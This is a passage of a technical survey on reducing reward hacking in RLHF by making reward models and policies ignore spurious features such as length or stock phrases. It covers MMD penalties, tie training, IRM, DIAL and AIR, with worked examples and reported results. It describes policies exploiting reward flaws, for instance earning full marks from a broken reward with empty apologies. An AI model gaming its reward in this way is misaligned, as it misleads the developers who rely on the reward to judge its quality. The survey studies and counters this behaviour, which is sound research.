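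The paper also connects invariance with domain generalisation. Suppose two domains share the same causal relations and mix of labels, and differ only in the non-causal link between feature and label. Under some further conditions, the invariant predictor with the lowest loss in the first domain also has the lowest loss of any invariant predictor in the second. In the helpfulness task, a model without a penalty did worse than chance once the link between sentiment and votes had reversed. Models with the matching penalty did much better after the reversal, but were slightly less accurate on familiar data.

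The theory assumes that the part of the text unaffected by the feature is also statistically independent of it. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that a common cause of the two can break this assumption, and that their penalty then discards more information than it should. This probably happens with summaries, because a post with more to report leads to a summary that is longer and has more main points.

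### The causal reward model

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to RLHF. The method sorts responses into $M$ bins by the named feature, such as length, and penalises differences between the bins' reward distributions.

The penalty is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions. It considers a large class of functions and finds the one whose average differs most between them. With a similarity function $k$, called a kernel, its square has a simple form:

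$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)],$$

where $a$ and $a'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $b$ and $b'$ from $Q$. Take the Gaussian kernel $k(a,b) = e^{-(a-b)^2/2}$. If every short response scores 0 and every long one scores 1, the squared MMD is 0.79. If the short ones all score 0 and the long ones score −1 or 1 equally often, it is 0.35, although the averages are equal. A penalty on the difference in averages would miss this second case.

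The full training loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big] + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'}),$$

where $P_m$ is the distribution of rewards in bin $m$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of bins, and 60 bins give 1,770 different pairs.

The unconditional version of the penalty compares rewards between length bins across all responses. The conditional version makes the same comparison separately within the preferred responses and within the rejected ones. Suppose that 70% of long responses and 30% of short ones are preferred, and that the reward is 1 for every preferred response and 0 for every rejected one. Long responses then average 0.7 and short ones 0.3, so the unconditional penalty is positive. The conditional penalty is zero, because the reward doesn't vary with length within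 either group.

The conditional version therefore keeps more of the information in the labels, which helps if the labels are right. But if labellers chose some responses just because they were long, a reward that reproduced all those choices would still satisfy this version. Wang and colleagues include this possibility in their causal graph, as an arrow from the feature directly to the label. With that arrow, their graph supports only the unconditional version, for the same reason as in the example of the accurate or long summaries. They justify the conditional version on practical grounds.

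### When longer summaries really are better

A simple model shows what the unconditional penalty costs when length goes with quality. Measure length $\ell$ and coverage $c$ in standard deviations from their averages, and suppose both follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8. Then

$$c = 0.8\,\ell + 0.6\,u,$$

where $u$ is the part of coverage that length does not predict. Suppose also that coverage is all that readers care about, so that $c$ is the true reward and padding adds nothing.

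A reward independent of length can have a correlation of at most 0.6 with coverage. The best such reward is proportional to $u$, or equivalently to $c - 0.8\,\ell$. The table compares it with the true reward and with a reward model that overrates length. The fourth column gives the average true quality of the summary that each reward scores highest out of 16 ordinary ones.

| Reward | Independent of length? | Pairs ranked correctly | True quality, best of 16 | Score change from padding by 2 standard deviations |
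|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, $c$ | No | 100% | 1.77 | 0 |
| Overrates length, $c + 0.5\,\ell$ | No | 93% | 1.73 | +1.0 |
| Best independent reward, $c - 0.8\,\ell$ | Yes | 70% | 1.06 | −1.6 |

Only the true reward is counterfactually invariant to padding, and the penalty rules it out. The independent reward omits the part of true quality that length predicts, which is 64% of its variance, and subtracts points for every added word. If a summary grows in the usual way, with one standard deviation more words and 0.8 more coverage, its score stays the same. A policy could even raise its score by deleting useful material. Cutting a sentence that adds 0.3 to coverage and 0.5 to length lowers true quality by 0.3 but raises the score by 0.1.

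A small $\lambda$ does less damage, and some value might exactly cancel the original overrating of length. But the penalty doesn't indicate when the weight on length is correct. It keeps shrinking as the weight falls from 0.5, past the correct value of zero, to −0.8. The preference loss works against this, but it depends on the labels, which may themselves overrate length. The conditional version doesn't solve the problem either, because longer summaries still tend to cover more, even among the preferred ones.

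The biased reward is better on ordinary summaries, and the independent one is safer if the policy would otherwise write pages of filler. Between these extremes, the choice depends on how hard the developer optimises and how much of the link between length and quality is real.

### Four tests of the causal reward model

Wang and colleagues tested both versions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and trained a policy with PPO in each experiment.

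Each prompt in the sycophancy test contained a question and a suggested answer that the user claimed to be unsure about. The team planted a bias by adding "Yes, you are right." to the start of the preferred response 80% of the time and to the rejected one the other 20%. After training, they sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. All 50 contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts with an ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the unconditional version and 19.8% with the conditional one, averaged over three runs of PPO.

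The causal graph can explain why the conditional version did better here. The team added the phrase based on which response was already preferred, so the label influenced the text, and the correct condition compares responses with the same label. The improvement is probably smaller than the numbers suggest, because a policy that used the phrase in 90% of its responses to every prompt would produce it 50 times in a row for only about 0.5% of prompts. The suggested answer in the prompt was also the correct one, so agreeing with the user was accurate. The experiment shows that the penalty can weaken a habit of using a fixed phrase, which is easier than stopping a model from endorsing false beliefs.

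In the length experiment, Wang and colleagues trained policies on the Alpaca instructions with many settings and compared their responses with the starting model's. At similar lengths, policies trained with either version of the method beat the starting model more often than policies trained on an ordinary reward model with a length penalty did. They also ranked 50 responses to each prompt using reward models trained at different values of $\lambda$, and short responses ranked higher as $\lambda$ increased. They interpret this as a reduction in bias, but in the example above, raising $\lambda$ far enough biases the reward model against length.

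Concept bias is a false link between a topic and a judgement. The team altered three review datasets so that every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food in restaurant reviews, and trained policies to classify reviews as positive or negative. The table averages results over three concepts for each dataset. Accuracy is measured on reviews that mention the concept, and bias is how far a mention shifts the prediction, regardless of direction.

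| Reviews | Ordinary: accuracy | Ordinary: bias | Unconditional: accuracy | Unconditional: bias | Conditional: accuracy | Conditional: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70.1 | 13.9 | 97.7 | 3.8 | 98.6 | 0.6 |
| IMDB | 73.9 | 18.2 | 88.0 | 11.7 | 57.6 | 6.2 |
| Amazon | 67.0 | 9.9 | 65.3 | 2.3 | 82.4 | 1.8 |

Both versions reduced the bias for all nine concepts, and the conditional version reduced it more on average. But the conditional version's accuracy on the IMDB film reviews fell to 57.6%, and guessing would give about 50%. A classifier that guesses has no concept bias, so low bias is worth little without accuracy. The ordinary policy's 70% on Yelp is also surprisingly low for such an easy task, so some of the gain may come from more stable training rather than invariance.

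The discrimination test used 35,567 examples that mentioned demographic groups, taken from a public preference dataset and sorted into 60 bins. The team then asked the policies to make decisions about people, such as who should have priority for a kidney transplant, and estimated how much gender, race and age affected the answers. The average effect was 0.121 with the ordinary reward model, 0.084 with the conditional version and 0.058 with the unconditional one. Most of the improvement came from questions that only implied the person's group. However, the conditional version increased the effect of implied gender from 0.181 to 0.264. The general quality of the policies' responses differed little in GPT-4's evaluation.

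Here, with human labels and no planted link, the unconditional version did best overall, as one would expect from the causal graph. But a developer does not usually know which graph applies, and the best version differed between tests.

### Separate heads for length and quality

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, do not bin responses. Their reward model has two output layers, called heads, that share the rest of the network. One produces a quality reward $r^Q$ and the other a length reward $r^L$. Their sum is trained on the comparisons in the usual way, with an added term

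$$\big|\rho(r^Q, L)\big| - \rho(r^L, L),$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens and $\rho$ is the correlation within a batch of responses. Minimising this term pushes the quality head towards zero correlation with length and the length head towards a correlation of one. Another term keeps the two heads' weights at right angles. After training, the developer discards the length head and optimises the policy on $r^Q$ alone.

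The length head can fit the labellers' preference for long answers, so the quality head does not have to. However, the quality head must still be uncorrelated with length. In the model of coverage above, where everything is normally distributed, this leads to the same reward as the independence penalty, $c - 0.8\,\ell$.

Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that people wrote and ranked. In 66% of the test comparisons, the preferred answer was the longer one. Making the reward ignore length cut a rank correlation between the two from 0.42 to 0.01, while overall accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4% where the longer answer was preferred, but rose from 39.3% to 45.4% where the shorter one was.

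Even with almost no correlation between reward and length, the reward model scored the longer answer higher in more than half of the comparisons that the shorter answer had won. Some of these comparisons may be harder. But the training term measures correlation across responses to different prompts, so it can be zero while the reward model still gives a higher score to the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

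When answers were of similar length, GPT-4 scored policies trained on the quality head higher than policies trained on an ordinary reward model. This held with both PPO and a simpler algorithm, even when training with the ordinary reward model included a length penalty, clipped rewards and more tuning. Eight students also compared policies matched for length, using 60 prompts at each of three lengths, and preferred the ODIN policies at all three. In both comparisons, matching for length keeps a judge's preference for long or short answers from deciding the result.

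### Borrowing responses from other prompts

The designer can also change the preference data so that the feature no longer predicts the label. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), short for "robust reward model", divides the causes of a preference into two kinds. Some depend on the prompt, such as whether a summary covers the main points of the post. Others, which the paper calls artifacts, depend only on the responses, such as length, bold text or a stock opening.

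For each comparison, their code borrows responses from two other prompts and labels the new pairs by two rules:

1. A response written for the prompt beats a borrowed one.
2. Two borrowed responses tie.

For a post about a dispute with a landlord, a 30-word summary of that post is labelled better than a 120-word summary of a post about a wedding. Two summaries of other posts are labelled a tie, even if one is long and the other short. These comparisons make length a weaker predictor of the winner across the whole dataset, and they do the same for any other artifact, including ones that nobody has named.

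Liu and colleagues started with 700,000 comparisons. They randomly sampled half of the new pairs and kept those for which an ordinary reward model's predicted probability differed from the label by at least 0.2, with ties labelled 0.5. Adding these to the original comparisons gave 2.4 million in total. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. It rose most on difficult chat comparisons, from 51.5% to 65.6%, but fell on reasoning, from 94.6% to 90.6%.

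They then used each reward model to label responses, trained policies on those labels with DPO, and had an AI judge compare the policies' answers with GPT-4's. The length-controlled win rate estimates how often a policy's answer would win if both answers were equally long.

| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
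| ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
| RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |
| RRM without ties | 51.7% | 43.2% | 1,722 |

RRM did best on both measures. ODIN has a lower plain win rate than the ordinary reward model but a much higher length-controlled win rate, so its ranking depends on how much the judge's preference for longer responses should count. The ties made little difference, so nearly all of RRM's improvement came from pairing on-topic responses with off-topic ones.

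Liu and colleagues argue that their extra pairs remove any causal link from artifacts to the predicted preference. But a flexible network can also fit these pairs by learning to reject off-topic responses and to treat two off-topic responses as equal. It can still prefer the longer of two on-topic responses, because the original biased comparisons remain in the data. A policy mostly produces on-topic responses during optimisation, so this bias would matter most there. The results suggest that the method weakens the preference for length in practice, but the argument does not guarantee it.

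The first rule can also produce wrong labels. If someone asks for help with a crime, a rejected response that provides it would be labelled better than a harmless response borrowed from another prompt. Accuracy on safety comparisons nevertheless rose from 78.5% to 83.9%.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) also adds data, but does so by generating new answers. It uses a causal graph, which separates the attributes that determine quality from the spurious ones, to guide both the writing and the labelling of these answers.

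### Training on ties

Two summaries borrowed from other posts tie because both are useless for the prompt. A tie between two good summaries of the same post is more informative. If only one is padded, teaching the reward model to score them equally directly trains counterfactual invariance to padding.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse this method, called tie training, for DPO with a policy whose implicit reward is a weighted sum of features. Take two features, coverage and length. For each comparison, let $c$ and $\ell$ now be the preferred response's coverage and length minus the rejected one's. If the differences in reward are small, unlimited data gives length the weight

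$$w_\ell = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[c^2]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell] - \mathbb{E}[c\,\ell]\,\mathbb{E}[c]}{\mathbb{E}[c^2]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell^2] - \mathbb{E}[c\,\ell]^2}.$$

The reward model's weight on length can be nonzero because preferred responses are longer on average, or because length is correlated with coverage. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't change either of these.

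However, the two effects cancel exactly if the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and depend only on coverage. In that case, length gets no weight with unlimited data. The theorem allows for this exception by saying that the weight is "generically" different from zero. The problem arises when length predicts the labels beyond what coverage explains, for instance because of how the data was selected.

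For example, let β = 1, $\mathbb{E}[c] = 0.2$, $\mathbb{E}[\ell] = 0.1$, $\mathbb{E}[c\,\ell] = 0.2$, and let both mean squares be 1. Length then gets a weight of 0.125 and coverage 0.375. Now add an equal number of ties, in which both responses have the same coverage, their lengths differ with a mean square of 1, and a coin toss decides which is labelled as preferred. The weight on length falls to 0.061, and that on coverage rises slightly to 0.388. Unlike the independence penalty, ties push the weight on length towards zero but not past it, so they do not make the model penalise long summaries.

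*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* describes a test in which a 1-billion-parameter model chose the better of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined quality, but irrelevant details such as the street number correlated almost perfectly with it in training. After ordinary DPO, the model's accuracy was 92% on data like the training data and 64% when the correlation was reversed. Adding 30% ties (pairs of equally good hotels) with large differences in the irrelevant details raised accuracy on the reversed data to 87% and left accuracy on the other data unchanged. Ties with small differences in those details raised accuracy on the reversed data only to 77%, so the gain did not come just from having more data.

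Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, later addressed which ties to use. For a tie with a difference in implicit reward of $m$, the loss averaged over both possible labels is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big],$$

and the strength of its push on the model is proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$. This is 0 when the model is already indifferent, 0.46 for $m = 1$ and 0.96 for $m = 4$. The simplest version of the method therefore trains a model on the ordinary comparisons, scores a pool of candidate ties and keeps those with the largest differences. Under assumptions about how the ties are distributed, this is the best selection that uses only the scores. A more expensive version estimates each tie's effect from gradients and the curvature of the loss.

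On a new version of the hotel task with reversed correlations, accuracy was 92.1% with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ones. On the hotel task, 300 selected ties also did better than 750 random ones. In another task, the safer of two responses was always preferred, and in training it usually contained more emojis. Selecting ties raised accuracy on that task from 59.3% to 68.4%.

Moya and colleagues built these ties by replacing the irrelevant hotel details or deleting the emojis, which leaves quality unchanged. They acknowledge that equal quality isn't guaranteed in ordinary text. If some supposed ties pair a good answer with a poor one, selection could make the problem worse, because an accurate model will score the two answers far apart and the method will choose those pairs first.

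Finding true ties also requires a judge. A reader of the researchers' account raised the case where labels come from a quick look and ties come from a more careful look that is prone to many of the same errors. The researchers replied that tie training could then reduce reliance on what appeals at a quick look, but could not improve on the careful judge.

### Using invariance as a test

A designer can also use the same pairs to detect whether the reward depends on the feature, instead of using them to remove that dependence. Veitch and colleagues call this a stress test, which means changing an irrelevant part of the input and checking whether the prediction changes. Fein and colleagues did this with their stretched mathematics answers.

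Liu and colleagues tested which responses a reward model selects as well as how it scores them. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of preferred training responses, then put it at the start of a random share of new responses and ran best-of-8 and best-of-64 sampling. The ordinary reward model selected responses with the phrase more often than RRM did. This test is more useful to a developer than scores alone because it shows whether the model's dependence on the phrase is strong enough to affect the outcome of optimisation.

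Moya and colleagues reduce the measure to a single number by averaging $m^2$ over a set of ties kept out of training. In the coverage example, with summaries padded by two standard deviations, this average is 0 for the true reward, 1.0 for the reward that overrates length, and 2.6 for the independent reward, which is the only one of the three that would have passed a test of independence.

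## Requiring the reward to hold across training domains

Most methods for making a reward ignore a feature require the designer to name that feature. Domain labels can be used instead. If length predicts preferences in some data sources but not in others, a training method can use that difference to reduce the reward model's reliance on length, even if nobody has identified length as a problem. The developer only has to record where each comparison came from, such as Reddit, a news site or a hospital.

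### What each method holds constant

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, looks for an internal representation on which the same final classifier is the best one in every training domain. Write $R^e$ for the average loss in domain $e$, $\Phi$ for the representation and $w$ for the classifier. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) give the objective as

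$$\min_{\Phi,w}\;\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\tilde w}R^e(\tilde w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

Solving this exactly would mean finding the best classifier for each domain again after every change to the representation. The practical version lets the network output its scores $r$ directly, fixes $w$ as a multiplier equal to 1, and penalises the gradient with respect to that multiplier:

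$$\min_r\;\sum_e\left[R^e(r)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R^e(w\,r)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right].$$

In a reward model, $w$ multiplies every difference between scores. The derivative is zero when neither increasing nor decreasing $w$ slightly would lower the loss in that domain. The practical version therefore pushes a given score difference to predict the same win rate in every domain. Suppose a reward model separates every pair of summaries by two points, and the higher-scoring summary wins in 88% of pairs from Reddit but 60% of pairs from news. No single scale suits both domains, so the penalty is positive.

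Risk extrapolation, which Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2021, holds the loss itself constant. Its usual form, V-REx, adds the variance of the losses across the $K$ domains to their average:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_e R^e+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_e(R^e).$$

Domain-adversarial training, which dates from 2015, keeps the distribution of the network's internal representations the same across domains. An extra output head learns to predict which domain an input came from, while the rest of the network learns to make that prediction fail. Predicting the domain doesn't require preference labels, so one of the domains can have none.

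### A length rule and a quality rule

Suppose a reward model must follow one of two rules for choosing between summaries, and is trained on comparisons from two domains of equal size. The quality rule picks the better summary, but it disagrees with the labels on a quarter of pairs because labellers sometimes prefer the worse one.

| Rule | Error in domain A | Error in domain B | Average error | Variance |
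|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the longer summary | 10% | 40% | 25% | 0.0225 |
| Pick the better summary | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 |

Ordinary training minimises the average error, which is the same for both rules. With the variance penalty, the objective is 0.25 + 0.0225λ for the length rule and 0.25 for the quality rule, so training selects the quality rule for any positive λ.

IRM makes the same choice for a different reason. If a rule errs with probability $\varepsilon$, it should ideally score the summary it picks $\log[(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon]$ points above the other. For the length rule, this lead is 2.20 points in domain A and 0.41 in domain B, so no single lead is best in both. For the quality rule, it is 1.10 points in both domains.

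The strength of the penalty matters when the misleading rule has the lower average error. If the length rule erred on 10% and 30% of pairs, its average error would be 20% and its variance 0.01. Only a λ above 5 would then select quality.

If the length rule errs on 10% of pairs in both domains, its variance is zero, so its loss is 0.10 and the quality rule's is 0.25 for every value of λ. The IRM penalty is also zero, since a lead of 2.20 points is best in both domains. Neither penalty removes the length rule, because nothing in the training data distinguishes it from a rule that is simply more accurate.

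The IRM and V-REx penalties differ when one domain is harder than the other. Suppose a reward model scores responses only on quality. In domain A the differences in quality are obvious, so it scores the response it prefers 2.20 points higher and is wrong on 10% of pairs. In domain B they are subtle, so the gap is 0.41 points and it is wrong on 40%. Its confidence matches its accuracy in both domains, so the IRM penalty is zero. But its loss is 0.33 in A and 0.67 in B, so V-REx penalises it, even though the losses differ only because B is harder.

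### Invariant risk minimisation on text

Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRM on book reviews, news articles and film descriptions, with a misleading cue that varied in strength between two training domains and reversed in the test data. They linked the cue to the label in three ways, based on causal distinctions from Veitch and colleagues: the label produced the cue, a hidden common cause linked the two, or the selection of examples did. In the first kind of test, they flipped 20% of the training labels and inserted a neutral word, such as "moon" or "sun", before common words throughout each text. The inserted word matched the label in 70% of examples in one training domain and 90% in the other, but always indicated the wrong label in the test data.

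On the book reviews, accuracy on this test was 11.7% with ordinary training and 67.2% with IRM. IRM did better in all nine combinations of dataset and mechanism, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On familiar data, where the cue was still useful, its accuracy was 2.2 to 11.7 points lower than ordinary training's.

IRM was also less sensitive to noisy labels. As the share of flipped labels rose from zero to 25%, the accuracy of ordinary training on the reversed book reviews fell from 41% to 6%, because the inserted word became a more reliable predictor of the label than the text. IRM's accuracy stayed at about 67%. This is encouraging for preference data, although the labels were flipped at random.

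In the trials that the team used to choose λ, ordinary training beat every version of IRM in all 12 combinations of dataset and label noise where a common cause linked the cue and the label. The main comparison shows the opposite, and the team does not explain the difference.

Two further tests used less artificial cues. One used biographies in which the person's gender matched the majority gender of their profession 99% of the time in one training domain, 80% in the other, and never in the test data. IRM raised average accuracy across ten pairs of professions from 43.4% to 78.8%. For attorneys and paralegals, the pair with the most similar biographies, it raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still worse than guessing.

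The other test placed actors' names in film reviews, with Morgan Freeman usually in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. When the name contradicted the review, accuracy was 57.4% with ordinary training and 67.1% with IRM at λ = 100. On unaltered reviews, IRM was less accurate, at 71.6% against 75.9%. The penalty also partly reversed the cue instead of making the model ignore it, since positive reviews became easier to classify when they contained the name usually found in negative ones. An invariance penalty on a reward model could similarly turn a preference for long answers into a preference for short ones.

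Choosing λ is difficult in practice. The team chose λ = 100 by comparing accuracy on data with the cue reversed, data that a developer would not have. They then used λ = 1,000 for the biographies, while in the actor test λ = 10 gave the best overall accuracy. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already encountered the same difficulty with images.

The method also needs suitable domains. Grunenwald and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Dranker and colleagues found little benefit from IRM when the domains were the natural genres of a language dataset. The benefit was greater when they built the domains to differ in a known bias. But a developer who can build such domains can already identify the feature, and could remove it with the more direct methods.

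IRM also fails if the relationship it should preserve changes between domains. If Reddit readers value coverage much more than hospital staff do, the best scale for a coverage-based reward differs between the two domains, and a strong penalty suppresses coverage along with length. Differences in label frequency between domains can cause a similar problem when the label influences the text. Pairwise comparisons avoid the label-frequency problem because the order of the two responses is arbitrary, so each position can be made to win half the time in every domain.

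A more serious limitation is that the team trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen network of about 66 million parameters. Reward-model developers usually train far more of the network. A network flexible enough to fit every training comparison, including the mislabelled ones, has almost no loss in any domain, so its variance penalty and IRM penalty are both close to zero, whichever features it uses.

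### How well reward models transfer

Real preference datasets differ enough to matter. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on others, using three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. The table gives the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on the original labels, for the three helpfulness datasets.

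| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 | 64.7 | 77.3 |

Across all six datasets and two model families, a reward model trained on another dataset was on average 5.2 points less accurate than one trained on the test dataset's own comparisons. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports a similar pattern with three datasets, where the model trained on the matching dataset usually did best. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) reports that the overlap between training and test comparisons helped explain which datasets transferred well.

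The diagonal of the table also shows the problem with V-REx. Even when trained on the matching dataset, the model was 79.3% accurate on HelpSteer3 but 72.6% on Anthropic Helpful. Part of the variance in loss therefore comes from some datasets being harder than others, and a strong penalty could reduce that variance by making the model worse on HelpSteer3.

Le and colleagues caution that their datasets differ in several ways at once, including prompts, response styles and labelling rules, so they cannot say which difference causes the errors. This matters because an invariance penalty does harm when the labelling rules differ.

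Their own remedy, ANCHOR, penalises the reward model for moving its internal representations away from those of the pretrained network, and does not compare domains. They tested it on reward models trained on labels from a smaller model. On new datasets, these models scored an average of 6.4 points below a model trained on those datasets with the original labels, and ANCHOR reduced the gap to 5.5 points. It thus recovered most of the loss from the poorer labels, but most of the loss from changing datasets remained. Reward models trained with ANCHOR also picked the best of four UltraFeedback responses 2.2 points more often, but the team did not train a policy.

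Transfer between datasets also isn't always the right goal. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on prompts that expressed different users' preferences for how a response should be written. The best model chose the right response only 49.3% of the time. A reward designed to stay the same for every group of users would do badly on such a test unless the prompt specifies which preference applies.

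### Matching the representations of two domains

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) applies the domain-adversarial approach to reward models. Its method, DIAL, trains on labelled comparisons from a source domain and unlabelled responses from a target domain. Because DIAL uses target data, it is domain adaptation rather than domain generalisation.

DIAL adds two heads to one language model. The reward head minimises the usual Bradley–Terry loss on the source comparisons. The other head is a critic $d$, which estimates how far apart the two domains' representations are:

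$$\max_d\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[d(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[d(x,y)],$$

with a penalty that keeps the critic's slope close to 1. The maximum approximates the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance over which one would have to move the points of one distribution to turn it into the other. If the target's representations are those of the source shifted by 3 units, the distance is 3. Training alternates between updating the critic to raise the estimate and updating the language model to lower it.

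Wu and Choudhury support the method with a theorem. If the reward changes by at most $K$ for each unit of distance between texts, the error in the target domain is at most the error in the source domain plus $K/2$ times the Wasserstein distance between the domains. However, training cannot change the distance in the theorem, which is between two sets of texts. DIAL reduces the distance between the network's representations of those texts, and the theorem does not guarantee that DIAL matches good responses in one domain with good responses in the other.

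They tested DIAL with a 2-billion-parameter model on four kinds of transfer. The last column of the table gives results for a reward model trained on labelled target data, which DIAL is meant to work without. The essay results are rank correlations with human scores, and the others are accuracies.

| Source and target | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
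| Formal rewrites to original Reddit posts | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| Ten safety examples to the full dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 99.9% |
| Fragments of arguments to whole essays | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

For translated posts, DIAL did as well as training on target labels. In the safety test, the source and target came from the same dataset, so DIAL was making up for a shortage of labels rather than a change of domain. DIAL fell furthest short of training on target labels with the essays, probably because whole essays differ so much from short fragments. A simpler baseline that also trained the model to imitate preferred source responses had a slightly higher rank correlation than DIAL on the essays, 0.562.

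Another experiment tested a spurious feature directly. The model had to find the odd one out in a list of foods, such as a vegetable among four fruits. Choosing the item that was not a fruit always worked in the source data, but failed when the target lists were mostly sauces or snacks. Across 20 pairs of categories, accuracy rose from 31.8% with source labels alone to 55.9% with DIAL, compared with 20% for guessing.

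Wu and Choudhury point out that matching representations across domains can fail. Suppose the source lists have a vegetable among fruits and the target lists have a fruit among vegetables. The network can match the two domains' representations perfectly and still follow the rule "not a fruit", which is wrong for every target list. Or suppose the representation is a single number, which is 1 for good responses and 0 for bad ones in the source domain, and the reverse in the target domain. If half the responses in each domain are good, the two distributions are identical and the distance between them is zero, but a reward that ranks source pairs correctly ranks every target pair incorrectly.

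### DIAL during policy training

Wu and Choudhury used the policy's own responses as the unlabelled target data during PPO training. They used 227 prompts, some of which only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The true reward was a larger language model's judgement of whether the policy complied or refused correctly. After each of 20 passes through the prompts, they sampled new responses from the policy and adapted the reward model to them. Over three random seeds, true reward rose faster than with a fixed reward model and was also higher on held-out prompts.

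This is direct evidence of a better policy, which most work on invariance lacks. But the experiment was small and measured a fairly simple choice between complying and refusing. Wu and Choudhury also did not compare the gains in proxy and true reward, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the improvement came from a smaller gap between them.

Matching the policy's responses to the source responses has a further drawback when training improves the policy. Suppose half of the source responses are good and 80% of the policy's latest responses are. If the representations match exactly, the reward model must give both sets the same distribution of scores. If it correctly rates half of the source responses as good, it will also rate only half of the policy's responses as good, so it will misjudge at least 30% of them. The critic cannot distinguish better quality from more padding, since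 both make the new responses differ from the old.

No published study appears to have trained a language reward model with the IRM or V-REx penalty, optimised a policy against it, and measured the resulting proxy-reward gap. The case for using these penalties against reward hacking therefore rests on evidence from classifiers and on the argument about spurious features.

### An invariance penalty on the policy

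Wang, Yao and colleagues applied the variance penalty to the policy instead. Their paper, *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), treats each way of wording a request as a domain. A policy might refuse a harmful request when it is direct but comply when the user presents it as part of a story. The team put each request into several forms. Some were multiple-choice or true-or-false questions that a program could mark, and others were open-ended prompts whose responses a language model had to judge.

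They found a flaw in the symmetric penalty. With two domains, the V-REx objective is

$$\frac{R_1+R_2}{2}+\frac{\lambda}{4}(R_1-R_2)^2,$$

and its derivative with respect to $R_1$ is $\tfrac12[1-\lambda(R_2-R_1)]$. Suppose the loss is 0.1 on multiple-choice questions and 0.4 on open-ended ones. Once λ exceeds 3.3, this derivative is negative, and training can lower the objective by making the policy worse at multiple choice. The easier domain is also the one with the trustworthy reward, so the penalty sacrifices the better evidence.

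Their alternative, anchor invariance regularisation (AIR), uses the verifiable questions as a fixed reference. It penalises

$$\sum_{c\neq a}\big(R_c-\mathrm{sg}[R_a]\big)^2,$$

where $a$ is the verifiable form, $c$ runs over the open-ended forms, and sg means that the training code treats the value as a constant. The penalty can then change the policy's behaviour on open-ended prompts, but it has no term that directly makes the verifiable answers worse.

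The team trained a 14-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. The table gives the percentage of test requests that the policy handled correctly in every form. These requests were produced by different models and procedures from those used for training. GPT-4.1, which had not supplied the training reward, judged the open-ended responses.

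| Method | Safety | Moral reasoning | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.7 | 14.7 | 40.7 |
| GRPO with V-REx | 8.8 | 3.7 | 42.5 |
| GRPO with AIR | 60.8 | 47.8 | 61.1 |

AIR made the policy much better at safety, moral reasoning and mathematics. V-REx made it worse at safety and moral reasoning, and did the least harm in mathematics, where a program could check most of the answers and the domains differed less in reliability.

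In one test, Wang and colleagues deliberately broke the open-ended reward so that it gave full marks to any response containing a phrase such as "I am sorry". They left the marking of the verifiable questions unchanged. The policies trained with plain GRPO and with AIR both learned to earn nearly full marks from the broken reward. A separate judge found that the plain GRPO policy had learned little about safety, while the AIR policy did much better. Because their proxy rewards were similar, the proxy-reward gap was smaller with AIR.

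This is the closest these experiments come to the result that matters for reward hacking, though it concerns a penalty on the policy. The explanation is incomplete because AIR compares average rewards, not the content of responses. If the policy earns full marks both on the verifiable questions and for empty apologies, the penalty is zero and does not discourage the apologies. The penalty must therefore act earlier in training, while the two rewards still differ. AIR also needs a version of each task with a trustworthy answer, which summarising a Reddit post does not have.

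### When every training domain shares the cue

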